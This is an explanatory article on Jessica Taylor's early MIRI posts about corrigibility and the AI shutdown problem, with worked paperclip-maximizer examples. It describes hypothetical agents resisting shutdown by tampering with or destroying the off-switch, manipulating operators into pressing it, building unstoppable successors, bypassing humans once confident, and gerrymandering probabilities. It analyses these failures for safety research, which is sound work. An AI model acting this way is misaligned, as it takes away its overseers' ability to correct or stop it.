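# Jessica Taylor's early writing on corrigibility and the shutdown problem

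## The shutdown problem and utility indifference before Taylor's posts

Jessica Taylor is a computer scientist who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the safety of advanced AI. In 2015 and 2016 she wrote several short technical posts on corrigibility. An AI is corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct, change or stop it. Most of these posts concern the shutdown problem, a small test case for corrigibility. The problem is how to design a useful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press.

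Taylor became the fourth member of MIRI's core research team on 1 August 2015, according to MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015). She had recently completed a master's degree at Stanford, where she studied machine learning and probabilistic programming, and had worked with MIRI in her spare time for many months. Her posts appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF), which had opened to the public that March after several months of private use (MIRI, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). In *Welcome, new contributors!*, LaVictoire (2015) wrote that many of the forum's early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or from the group blog Less Wrong. He listed corrigibility as one of six research topics and ruled "non-technical philosophizing" off-topic.

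Taylor's *A First Look at the Hard Problem of Corrigibility*, about an agent that would defer to correction in general, came out in late 2015, when the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's December newsletter is live* (2015) listed it as new. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalizes an idea from the researcher Chris Olah, was out by early April 2016, and *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* came out later that year. Both 2016 posts respond to a proposal called utility indifference, then the main approach to the shutdown problem.

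### Why an agent would resist its off-switch

Suppose a machine scores every possible future by the number of paperclips in it and picks the action with the highest expected score, which is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. Left running, it will make 100 paperclips. Its operators have a button that stops it before it makes any, and there is a 40% chance that they will press it. If the machine leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.6 × 100 = 60. If it gives up one paperclip's worth of wire to tamper with the button, cutting the chance of a successful press to 1%, its expected score is 0.99 × 99, or about 98. So it tampers with the button, because shutdown would mean fewer paperclips. The machine needs no instinct for survival to do this, as *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, points out.

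Writing a shutdown routine into the machine's code doesn't help for long if the machine can edit that code. The routine lowers the expected number of paperclips, so deleting it is the action with the highest score.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, considered two other quick remedies and rejected both. One is to add penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. The agent then has a reason to search for ways to influence the programmers that don't count as "deception", and the search is dangerous even if it finds nothing. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The other remedy is to leave the agent uncertain about its own goal. An agent told to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans, but uncertain what that requires, would investigate whether opiates or stimulants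 work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

### The five requirements

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote the paper with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI released it in October 2014, ahead of a workshop in January 2015. The four did not expect anyone to fit shutdown buttons to real machines. They chose the button because shutdown is the crudest form of correction, and so the easiest to specify.

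Their model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers supply a normal utility function, U_a, which may contain mistakes, and a shutdown utility function, U_b, which rewards stopping safely. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five requirements:

1. U rewards shutting down if someone presses the button.
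2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to make someone else press it.
4. U rewards building subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_a.

Without the fourth item, an agent could start a copy of itself that has no shutdown button and then switch itself off. That would not be a shutdown in any sense the programmers care about.

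The third has recently lost some support. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) asks for an agent that shuts down on request, whether by a button or otherwise, in specified circumstances, does not try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He drops the demand that the agent never cause a request, because he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. That seems right for an agent that reports its own dangerous fault. But Soares and colleagues were concerned with an agent that gains from a button press, cannot reach the button, and deliberately does harm so that the programmers will press it. Under Thorstad's definition, only the demand for competence could rule out that agent.

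Thorstad also doubts that the conclusion that an agent would resist shutdown follows as readily as its proponents suppose. Staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with others, such as respect for human preferences, so the conclusion depends on all of the agent's goals and their relative weights. The paperclip maker has only one goal, so no such conflict arises.

### Joining two utility functions

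The simplest candidate for U is U_a if nobody presses the button and U_b if somebody does. Whether it works depends on the size of the reward in U_b. If U_b gives the paperclip maker 10 points for a safe shutdown, leaving the button alone scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64, while tampering still scores about 98, so the machine tampers. If the reward is 500 points, leaving the button alone scores 260. But if the machine can give up one paperclip to alarm its operators and raise the chance of a press to 99%, doing so scores about 496, so it tries to alarm them.

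Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, reproduced this seesaw in a simulated car factory. The agent running the factory could divert some production into lobbying to change when the public would press a button ending petrol car production. Each petrol car made before the press earned 2 points. When each electric car made after the press earned 1 point, the agent lobbied for a later press. At 2.5 points it lobbied for an earlier press, and at exactly 2 it didn't lobby.

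A balanced award therefore exists, but the programmers would have to know it in advance, and it changes with the machine's circumstances. A shutdown award of 100 at first gives the paperclip maker no reason to cause or prevent a press of the button. If it then acquires a second factory and can expect to make 1,000 paperclips, the award is far too low, and the machine again has a reason to protect itself from shutdown.

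### Armstrong's correction term

The solution is to have the agent calculate the balance itself. The idea goes back to Armstrong (2010). *Utility indifference* begins with an AI of uncertain motives and a guard ready to detonate explosives that would destroy it. Armstrong uses only one utility function, u, with no switch between goals. He arranges for an event X, such as the outcome of a quantum measurement, to set off the explosives. He groups possible worlds that share the same history up to that moment, and within each group he works out the expected utility of the worlds where X happens and of the worlds where it does not. In every world where X happens, he then changes the AI's utility by subtracting the expected utility of the group's X worlds and adding that of its non-X worlds. Both halves of each group now have the same expected utility, and Armstrong proved that the AI's decisions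 before X do not depend on how probable X is. The AI counts being blown up as no worse than success, so it has no reason to interfere with the detonator.

Soares and colleagues adapted this to the button. Write B for a press, ¬B for no press, and a for the agent's first action. The combined utility is

U = U_a, given ¬B

U = U_b + f(a), given B

and the correction term is the difference between two expected utilities:

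f(a) = E[U_a | ¬B, a] − E[U_b | B, a]

The first part adds the utility the agent would have expected if the button were not pressed, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from U_b if the button is pressed.

In the earlier version of the paperclip maker with a shutdown award of 10, the machine expects 100 without a press and 10 with one if it leaves the button alone, so f is 90. A press is then worth 10 + 90 = 100, the same as no press, so the expected total is 100 whatever the probability of a press. If the machine tampers with the button, it can make only 99 paperclips, so f falls to 89 and both branches are worth 99. If it alarms the operators, it also makes one fewer paperclip and scores 99. The machine therefore leaves the button alone, and would do so even if tampering reduced output by only a thousandth of a paperclip. It also obeys the button, because f is fixed by the time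 of a press, and adding a fixed number to every option does not change which option U_b ranks first.

### Where the correction fails

The expected value of U is E[U_a | ¬B, a] in both branches. Until the button is pressed, the agent therefore behaves exactly like one that maximizes U_a and is certain the button won't be pressed. Soares and colleagues derived the advantages of utility indifference, and then its defects, from this fact.

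It fails the requirement on successors completely. Imagine that the paperclip maker runs heavy machinery with software that it writes itself, and that making the software obey shutdown commands would mean producing one fewer paperclip. If it skips this step, the machinery will keep running after a press, an outcome to which U_b assigns −1,000. The correction then becomes 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, so the branch with a press is still worth 100. With obedient software both branches are worth 99, so the machine skips the step. The correction fully cancels the loss from a botched shutdown, however large that loss is. Arbital credits Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with this objection and draws a rule of thumb from it: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Another version of Armstrong's method, which he was about to publish, avoided this failure according to Soares and colleagues, but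 still left the agent acting on false beliefs and taking bad gambles.

The second defect is that the agent can gain by changing when the button gets pressed. Suppose that U_a gives the agent 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the toss, its expected score is 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, no press means heads, so E[U_a | ¬B] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. The coin is still fair, but tails now always comes with a press, and the correction makes up for the loss. This violates the requirement not to cause a press. If there were already an arm that pressed the button on heads, the agent would remove it, which violates the requirement not to prevent a press. Similarly, if the programmers tend to press the button when the agent gets what it counts as very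 good news, the agent has a reason to modify the programmers.

Armstrong's quantum measurement left less room for this. Part of his argument assumes that X is independent of everything that happened before it, and nobody can build an arm that makes the result of a quantum measurement depend on a coin toss. A button lacks this protection because people press it in response to earlier events.

That left one requirement fully met, shutting down after a button press, and one loosely met, maximizing U_a otherwise. Soares and colleagues called the problem "wide-open" and suspected that no simple combination of the two functions would solve it. U_b was also unfinished. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped abruptly, and might need to run for days if it had to take the structure down first. Holtman later proved that his design satisfies all five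 requirements in a broad class of simulated worlds, those without forces hostile enough to break its safety features. He also reported a case in which an agent meets all five and is still less corrigible than one would like, so the list is probably incomplete.

### Conditioning on B and do(B)

Soares and colleagues suggested that replacing conditional reasoning with some form of counterfactual reasoning might prevent the trick with the coin, but they left the details to future work. Taylor took up that suggestion in her 2016 posts, using a distinction that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard.

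A smoke alarm shows the difference between conditioning and intervening. Suppose that over 100 days there is smoke in the kitchen once, which sets off the alarm, and the alarm sounds on one other day for no reason. Someone who hears the alarm should put the chance of smoke at one in two, since one of the two alarms was real. This is conditioning, written P(smoke | alarm) = 1/2. If the person instead presses the test button, the alarm sounds but the chance of smoke is still one in a hundred, which Pearl writes as P(smoke | do(alarm)) = 1/100. The do() operator sets a variable from outside and removes the influence of its normal causes. The variable keeps its usual effects, so an alarm set off by the button still wakes the dog.

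With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so conditioning on ¬B makes heads certain. Under do(¬B), the agent instead considers what would happen if something outside the scenario kept the button from being pressed. The coin would still land heads half the time, so the arm is worth 5, the same as watching, and the agent would choose to watch if building the arm lost it any utility. An agent that used E[U_a | do(¬B)] in place of E[U_a | ¬B] would have nothing to gain from managing the news. But do(¬B) also removes the link between the button press and the operators' reasons for pressing, and both objections in Taylor's last post on the subject start from that missing link.

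## The hard problem of corrigibility: an agent that defers to correction

Utility indifference is meant to produce an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses its off-switch. Taylor opened her first post on the subject, *A First Look at the Hard Problem of Corrigibility*, by objecting that this misses the intuition behind corrigibility, which is that people want an agent that lets them shut it down and also wants them to have that ability.

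Yudkowsky coined the name "hard problem of corrigibility". In Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, he asks for an advanced agent that sees itself the way its programmers see it. They think that it is unfinished, that they may have made mistakes in it, and that it shouldn't do anything drastic without asking. If the agent calculated that some action had enormous expected utility, it would suspect an error and show the calculation to its programmers.

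An agent can easily handle a doubt it knows about by listing the possibilities, giving each a probability and taking the action with the best average result. Yudkowsky also wants to cover mistakes that are missing from the list, including mistakes in the formula the agent uses to learn what its programmers want. He writes that such wrongness "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over".

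Yudkowsky hoped that one short principle might produce all of this behaviour. Human values are complicated, and anyone who tries to write them down will leave things out. But aliens with quite different values would want the same deference from an AI they had built, and so would an AI building another AI. A description of deference might therefore not need the details of human values. He suggested having the AI imagine that it is prone to errors and is building a smaller AI, and asking it how it would want the smaller one to behave.

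He was wary of relying on the result. If nobody could state the principle formally and check it, programmers would have to train the AI to follow it using examples. An AI that deferred reliably while less intelligent than humans might then apply the principle differently once it was smarter. So he would keep specific safeguards, such as a suspend button, and treat general deference as a second line of defence.

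### Taylor's survey of models

Arbital's entry on corrigibility suggested starting by modelling one agent as believing that another has information it needs, then showing how the resulting behaviour falls short. Taylor set out to do this in a post without equations or theorems. She imagines an AI in the same world as one human and asks what the AI would do under various assumptions about that human, who is a perfect reasoner in nearly every case.

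If the human knows their own utility function and knows about the AI, but the AI can't look inside the human's head, the human sends the function in the most efficient code available, such as a computer program. No real person could write that program. If the human doesn't know that the AI exists, the AI has to infer the function from what the human does, much as economists infer preferences from choices. But this model leaves out the human's dealings with the AI, such as shutting it down, which are what corrigibility is about. The AI also gains by confronting the human with choices that reveal their preferences. Taylor's example is an AI that sets up trolley problems, the philosophers' dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, so that the human becomes a better "morality sensor".

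An AI that can look inside the human may learn faster by taking the brain apart, literally or metaphorically. Once it can predict what the human would do in any situation, it gains nothing from further observations. The outcome then depends entirely on whether its learning procedure was right from the start.

Taylor also considered humans who know less. A human who is unsure of their utility function and can't find out more will act on a weighted average of the possibilities, which is equivalent to having a known utility function. If a human instead discovers their values gradually through moral intuitions, the AI has a reason to keep them alive as a sensor, unless it can predict the intuitions from their brain. A human who is unsure about mathematics could write their utility function as an expression containing numbers too hard for them to compute, and leave the computing to the AI. But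 the human would still have to express all of human values as a mathematical problem.

Taylor concluded that simple uncertainty about the utility function doesn't make an AI corrigible. Each model in her survey fails because it needs either a human who can state their values or intuitions exactly or a learning procedure without errors, and nobody can supply these. The perfect reasoners in her models would also have little use for a corrigible AI, because they wouldn't make the design mistakes that correction is meant to fix. She guessed that a solution might treat humans as limited in some specific way that makes them want corrigible AIs, or might look completely different. She did not build a model with such limited humans, so her survey leaves that approach open.

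One reader replied that an AI could learn how people want it to behave, as well as what they ultimately want. The reader thought it shouldn't be hard for an AI to learn that people would rather it accept correction than dissect them to find out how they would have corrected it. The reader was much less sure that an AI that shared only people's ultimate goals would ever behave this way. Another reader suggested making the AI indifferent to what it will learn, perhaps by cancelling the value of information in its utility function. This would remove the motive for staging trolley problems, but the reader admitted that it wouldn't keep the human safe.

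### How uncertainty produces deference

A year later, a group centred on Berkeley published a more hopeful result. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a robot uncertain about a human's utility function can have a reason to leave its off-switch alone. In the game, the robot can act at once and bypass the human, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can let it proceed or switch it off.

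Suppose that the robot has a stock of steel and plans to make paperclips. It gives a 60% chance to a utility function on which people want paperclips, so that the plan is worth 10. It gives a 40% chance to one on which they want staples, so that the plan wastes the steel and is worth −10. Being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, a human who knows what people want will let it proceed if they want paperclips and switch it off if they want staples, so waiting scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot waits. In general, if u is the value of the plan, the robot gains this much by waiting for a rational human:

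Δ = E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the plan could turn out either good or bad.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot learns. When the robot is 99% sure that people want paperclips, waiting scores 9.9 and acting scores 9.8. Human error can then make acting the better choice. If the human makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, waiting still scores higher at 60% confidence, by 5.5 to 2. At 99% confidence, waiting scores 9.4 and acting scores 9.8, so the robot bypasses the human. In this example the robot stops deferring once its confidence passes 95%, which is how often the human is right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result for a human who signals their preferences to the robot. If the human is only partly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it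 is uncertain. The example above shows that a little uncertainty may not be enough.

There is a good case that the robot is right to stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot acting on the best estimate of a human's preferences does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and does better unless the human is perfectly rational. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. On this view, the robot deferred to get information that it now has.

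### Fully updated deference

These results assume that the robot has the correct utility function among its candidates. Suppose instead that people need the steel for a bridge, a use the robot hasn't considered. Suppose also that it can block the off-switch, study its operators until it knows whether paperclips or staples fit their behaviour better, and then make those. It expects this to be worth 10 either way, less 1 for the trouble, so this option scores 9, compared with 6 for waiting. The operators might restart a repaired robot after a shutdown, which would make shutdown less bad, but waiting would score higher only if the robot expected shutdown to be worth more than 7.5.

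Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The robot will eventually learn everything it thinks is worth learning, and then it will have no reason to defer. Because it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain. Similarly, the agent that Soares and colleagues described would respond to protests only by switching from opiates to stimulants.

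Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. Russell objected that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its programmers had assigned the true one zero probability. He added that if the AI's goal were slightly wrong and people got 99.9% of the achievable value, they would probably still do far better than they could on their own. Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't have to become certain. It stops asking when further evidence isn't worth the resources needed to get it, and he expects that any learning rule people now know how to specify would still leave it far from human values at that point. Astral Codex Ten described the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

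Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already constructed such a case. CIRL is a formal setting in which a robot learns a human's goals by interacting with the human. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which. In one robot in ten, a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus should be, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. This robot takes the risky action whatever the human advises, and ignores an order to shut down. One time in twenty the result is −50, which amounts to an average loss of 2.5, more than the human could gain even if everything else went perfectly.

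If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the human can get an expected value of 0.9. But if the robot can take a route where nobody can give the order, the faulty robot takes it, and the human incurs the loss again. Carey's example weakens Russell's point about small errors, because a single wrong character in the code can produce a very large error in value.

Milli and colleagues recognized the danger and showed that their robot follows an order only if the order is the best action under some utility function it considers possible. If shutting down is not the best action under any of them, the robot will ignore every order to shut down. They also found that a robot obeys too little when its model leaves out something people care about, and obeys more when its model includes irrelevant features, so they recommended erring on the side of obedience. One of their proposals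 is a trial period in which the robot follows every order. If its model predicts those orders badly, the robot defers from then on.

Carey replied that a robot might be unable to tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. During the trial it would see the human choose "the same" action every time and predict the choice perfectly. Afterwards it would always perform the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, it would never shut down again. He preferred a small override module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the robot was full of errors. The robot would also need to have no reason to remove the module, which is the shutdown problem again.

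Taylor made much of this argument in 2015. In her example, an AI that dissects a brain and then needs no more observations has fully updated. She objected to it for the same reason, that its learning procedure would have to be right from the start. Yudkowsky's argument adds that the AI will resist even before it has learned anything, because it expects to learn later. Taylor paid more attention to how an AI might manipulate people to get better evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues went further than Taylor by including a human who makes mistakes, but these are only random slips in deciding whether to press the switch. Their model doesn't include a human who built the robot wrongly.

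### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes corrigibility as singular target (CAST), which means training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal. He doesn't try to derive deference from uncertainty. He thinks that even an agent that knows exactly what its principal, the person in charge, wants shouldn't pursue it until the principal directs it to. According to podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary of his interview with Harms, earlier researchers tried to combine corrigibility with a useful goal, such as curing cancer, which gives the agent reasons to resist correction. Harms's agent would work on cancer only because its principal had asked it to.

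Like Yudkowsky, Harms thinks that corrigibility is much simpler than human values, and so easier to instil by training. He also expects that an imperfect but largely corrigible agent could be repaired, since it would let its principal fix the remaining flaws and would help. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, would defend its goal. The main drawback is that a corrigible agent could be misused. If the principal asked for a biological weapon, the agent would check that they understood the consequences and then build it.

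Jeremy Gillen, a former research fellow at MIRI, agrees with the target, but in a debate with Harms he objected to the method of finding cases where the agent isn't corrigible, patching them and repeating. He doesn't think this works as engineering, and would want a much deeper understanding of AI first. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about a trained-in principle, since testing can only reveal the failures that testers provoke. Harms's hope of repair also depends on where the flaw is, because the agent won't help if the flaw affects its willingness to accept repair. Harms thinks that companies should stop trying to build superintelligence and that an attempt at a corrigible one would fail. He defends CAST as the least bad target for those who go ahead anyway.

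*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) keeps the useful task but ranks it below several separate safety goals. It proves that the agent is exactly corrigible in one round of an off-switch game. For agents that create other agents, it bounds the probability of a safety violation, provided the agent learns each goal to within a small error. The sign error in Carey's example would break that condition.

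Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call corrigibility "anti-natural" because it runs counter to the machinery behind powerful general intelligence. They think that making exceptions for moments when programmers are correcting the AI would be much more fragile than giving it one unified set of dispositions. They also note that researchers have had trouble defining corrigible behaviour even in toy models. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an earlier draft of the supplement said that technical intuitions from such work were the real reason they were particularly confident that the problem is hard. Failed attempts by a small number of researchers are some evidence that the problem is hard, but much weaker evidence that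 it has no solution. They also don't refute Harms's claim that corrigibility is simple, because a goal can be easy to describe and still be hard to train into a capable AI.

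## A rule that ignores effects through the button

In 2016 Taylor returned to the shutdown button. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, her formalization of Chris Olah's idea, has the agent ignore any effects its actions have through the button when it compares its options. The proposal does not address what the agent believes about its own flaws.

The post introduces the idea with a different example. A separate program sets the size of an AI's reward, so the AI could increase its reward by rewriting that program. If the AI maximizes reward while ignoring effects through the program's source code, it has no reason to rewrite the program, because doing so would change the reward only through the code.

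### The definition

The rule involves an action A, a quantity B that the action may affect, and an outcome C that a utility function U scores. In the shutdown problem, B is the state of the button. An ordinary maximizer counts every effect of A on C, including those that pass through B. Olah and Taylor separate these effects by using one action to determine the button's state and another to determine everything else.

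Let d be the agent's distribution over actions, meaning the probability with which it takes each one, and let d′ be an alternative that it is considering. The agent finds the value of d′ in four steps:

1. Draw an action A from d and work out whether it leads to a press.
2. Draw a second action A′ from d′, independently of the first.
3. Work out what A′ would lead to if something outside set the button to the state found in step 1. This is do(B).
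4. Score the outcome with U, and average over all the draws.

In symbols:

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A ~ d, B ~ P(B | do(A)), A′ ~ d′ and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))

The distribution d is optimal if no alternative d′ has a higher value than d. One reader asked whether A and A′ are the same action when d and d′ are the same distribution. They have to be drawn separately, because if they were the same action, the button would always match what the agent did, and the rule would reduce to ordinary maximization.

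An ordinary maximizer can score each action once and take the best. Here the scores depend on how likely the button is to be pressed, which depends on how the agent tends to act. The agent therefore needs a distribution d that is a best response to the button probabilities d produces, which means d must be a fixed point.

Kakutani's fixed point theorem guarantees that one exists. Take the mapping that assigns to every distribution d the set of its best responses. This set is never empty, and it is convex, which here means that any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. The mapping also has a closed graph, which means that if a sequence of distributions approaches d and their best responses approach d′, then d′ is a best response to d. Under these conditions, some d must be a best response to itself. The same theorem guarantees the existence of Nash equilibria, the combinations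 of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own, and Taylor noted that a program for finding Nash equilibria could also find d. The computation would usually be hard, but she thought that the definition extended well to approximate solutions.

### A game with four actions

In Taylor's first example, the agent chooses among four actions. Making 10 paperclips prompts the humans to press the button. U counts paperclips if the humans don't press the button and rewards shutting down if they do.

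| Action | Does a press follow? | Worth without a press | Worth with a press | Worth in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary maximizer chooses by the last column and destroys the button. Under the new rule, the agent takes some probability p of a press as given. Shutting down then scores 10p, pressing the button 5p, making 10 paperclips 10(1 − p), and destroying the button 9(1 − p). Destroying the button never beats making 10 paperclips, because it makes one fewer paperclip and its only benefit is its effect on the button, which the rule ignores. Likewise, pressing the button never beats shutting down at once.

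No single action is optimal. If the agent always makes 10 paperclips, a press is certain, and with p = 1 it would do better to shut down. If it always shuts down, there is never a press, and with p = 0 it would do better to make paperclips. Its choice is stable only when both actions score the same, which requires 10p = 10(1 − p), or p = 1/2. Only making paperclips causes a press, so the agent must make paperclips half the time and shut down the other half.

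The rule gives this mixture a score of 5, but the mixture actually earns nothing. When the agent shuts down, nobody has pressed the button and there are no paperclips to count. When it makes 10 paperclips, the humans press the button and the paperclips no longer count. The 5 points come from combinations that never occur, such as the agent making 10 paperclips and nobody pressing the button.

A reader offered a smaller case with the same flaw. The agent outputs A, which is either 0 or 1. An opponent sees A and copies it as B, and the agent gets a point if A and B differ. B always equals A, so the agent never gets the point. Choosing A at random with equal odds still satisfies the rule, and the rule gives that choice a value of 1/2, because it ignores A's influence on B and pairs A with a B copied from a separate random draw.

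Taylor thought the rule quite similar to utility indifference. The difference is that it uses a realistic probability that the humans will press the button, whereas an agent with Armstrong's correction term behaves as if nobody will. If the humans in the game were 70% likely to press it whatever the agent did, Olah and Taylor's agent would score shutting down at 7 and making paperclips at 3, so it would shut down. Taylor suggested that the method might remove any incentive that works through a channel someone can define, but added that defining B precisely would be difficult in a real application.

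### Ten steps and a visible button

Her second game has ten steps. On each step the agent can make a paperclip, press or destroy the button, or shut down for the rest of the game. The humans press the button once there are 8 paperclips, if it still exists, and the agent can see whether they have pressed it. U is the number of paperclips unless the button is pressed, in which case it is the number of steps the agent spends shut down.

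The simple plans fail as before. An agent that makes a paperclip on every step causes the button to be pressed and earns 0. Given that press, it should have shut down at the start. An agent that shuts down at the start also earns 0, and since nobody pressed the button, it should have made 10 paperclips. An agent that destroys the button first earns 9, one less than it would earn by making 10 paperclips with the button untouched.

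Taylor proposed a mixture: make 7 paperclips and shut down, or make 8 and shut down, with equal probability. Only the eighth paperclip brings on a press, so p is 1/2. A plan to make n paperclips and then stop, whatever happens to the button, scores

(1 − p)n + p(10 − n)

When p is 1/2, this comes to 5 for every n, so making 10 paperclips scores as well as making 7. Taylor also listed an equal mixture of those two plans as optimal. Half the time, an agent using this mixture would see the humans press the button after the eighth paperclip and go on to make two more. She looked for another decision rule that would prevent this but couldn't find one that was reflectively stable, meaning that an agent following it would have no reason to replace it.

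Readers found that neither mixture is optimal, because both ignore what the agent can observe about the button. If p is 1/2, the agent can make 8 paperclips and then check the button. If it has been pressed, the agent shuts down for the last two steps and gets 2. Otherwise it makes two more paperclips and gets 10. The average is 6, compared with 5 for the mixtures.

When the agent can see whether the button has been pressed, continuing until a press scores 10(1 − p) + 2p, and shutting down at the start scores 10p. These are equal at p = 5/9, so the optimal agent starts making paperclips with probability 5/9 and shuts down at the start with probability 4/9. It stops when it sees a press, so the behaviour that worried Taylor disappears from this game without a new decision rule. The score still differs from the result. This mixture scores 50/9, or about 5.6, under the rule, but the agent earns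 only 2 points in five cases out of nine, an average of about 1.1.

### Ignoring warning signs

Another reader showed that the agent also ignores evidence that a press is coming. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then someone presses the button if the coin came up heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, and a staple is worth 2 if it isn't. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, which earns an average of 2.5.

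Under do(B), though, the coin has no connection with the button. A press is as likely after tails as after heads, so the rule gives a score of only 1.25 for following the coin, compared with 1.5 for always making a paperclip. The agent therefore always makes a paperclip.

Someone defended this result, arguing that the coin matters only through its effect on the button, and that the rule is meant to ignore the button's influence. But the first reader wanted more from a solution to the shutdown problem. An agent that sees its operators preparing to shut it down should infer that its goal is probably wrong and begin a safe shutdown early, still without trying to influence the button. Taylor had mentioned a version that does this, but it wasn't reflectively consistent.

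The defence is right about what Olah and Taylor set out to define. But for a real machine, the first reader's demand matters more, because the operators' reasons for wanting to press the button are often the best available evidence that something has gone wrong.

### Armstrong's fixed distribution

Armstrong proposed a simpler way to factor out a variable in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016). The ordinary expected utility of an action a is

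Σ_b P(b | a) · E[U | a, b]

where the sum runs over the possible states b of the button. Armstrong replaces P(b | a) with P(b), a probability that doesn't depend on the action. To get a value for P(b), he needs a second distribution over actions, one that the agent does not optimize. Olah and Taylor use the agent's own distribution for this purpose, which is why they need a fixed point and he doesn't. He suspected that his version might behave oddly, because there may be no natural choice for the second distribution.

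According to a reply under the note, the rule could go wrong if the second distribution consists of random actions and humans would see no reason to shut down an agent that acted at random. The agent will then be confident that nobody is going to press the button, and won't spend any resources on checking it, even if its real behaviour makes a press almost certain.

One reader suggested updating the probability as the game goes on. The agent would account for everything it had already done and treat only its next action as random, so it would start to watch the button after doing something alarming. But this version isn't reflectively stable. At any given moment, the agent regards the button as the result of a random draw with the current probabilities. It therefore has a reason to rewrite itself to keep those probabilities fixed, which would prevent the updating that was supposed to make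 it watch the button.

Three years later another reader found a worse flaw and called it an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's novels. The agent buys a lottery ticket and arranges for something to press the button if the ticket loses. Suppose the prize would pay for a million paperclips, the chance of winning is one in a million, and P(b) gives equal weight to a press and no press. The button now goes unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the no-press case adds 500,000 paperclips to the agent's score, even though the real chance of winning is still one in a million.

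### Gerrymandering

Taylor had raised the same trick with Armstrong in the spring of 2016, under his post *Double indifference is better indifference*, which deals with another loophole in utility indifference. She called the trick gerrymandering probability. The agent chooses when the button gets pressed so that favourable circumstances count for more in its score than their true probability warrants. The coin and the arm in the paper by Soares and colleagues are an early example.

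That loophole is in the correction term, which depends on the agent's expectations. An agent that expects its operators to change its utility function can get a larger correction by distorting its beliefs beforehand. Armstrong's *Example of double indifference* (2017) uses a fair coin. U_a gives 1 point on heads, U_b gives 1 on tails, and the operators will switch the agent from U_a to U_b before the toss. With undistorted beliefs, both functions are worth 1/2, so the correction is 0 and the agent expects 1/2 in total. If it first makes itself certain of heads, U_a appears to be worth 1 and U_b nothing, so the correction is 1 and the total rises to 1.5. The agent can gain from this even if the false belief later makes it turn down a good bet on tails. Armstrong's remedy is a second correction, which replaces the amount calculated with the new beliefs with the amount calculated with the present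 ones.

Taylor asked whether any of this dealt with gerrymandering. As she first understood the approach, the agent chooses a policy π, a plan for every situation, to maximize

v(π) = q(¬B) · E[U_a | do(π), ¬B] + q(B) · E[U_b | do(π), B]

with fixed weights q. In her example U_a rewards paperclips, U_b rewards staples, and each weight is 1/2. The agent receives between 1 and 10 units of resources, with equal probability. It may then press a button that switches its goal from paperclips to staples, and finally it makes as many objects as it has units.

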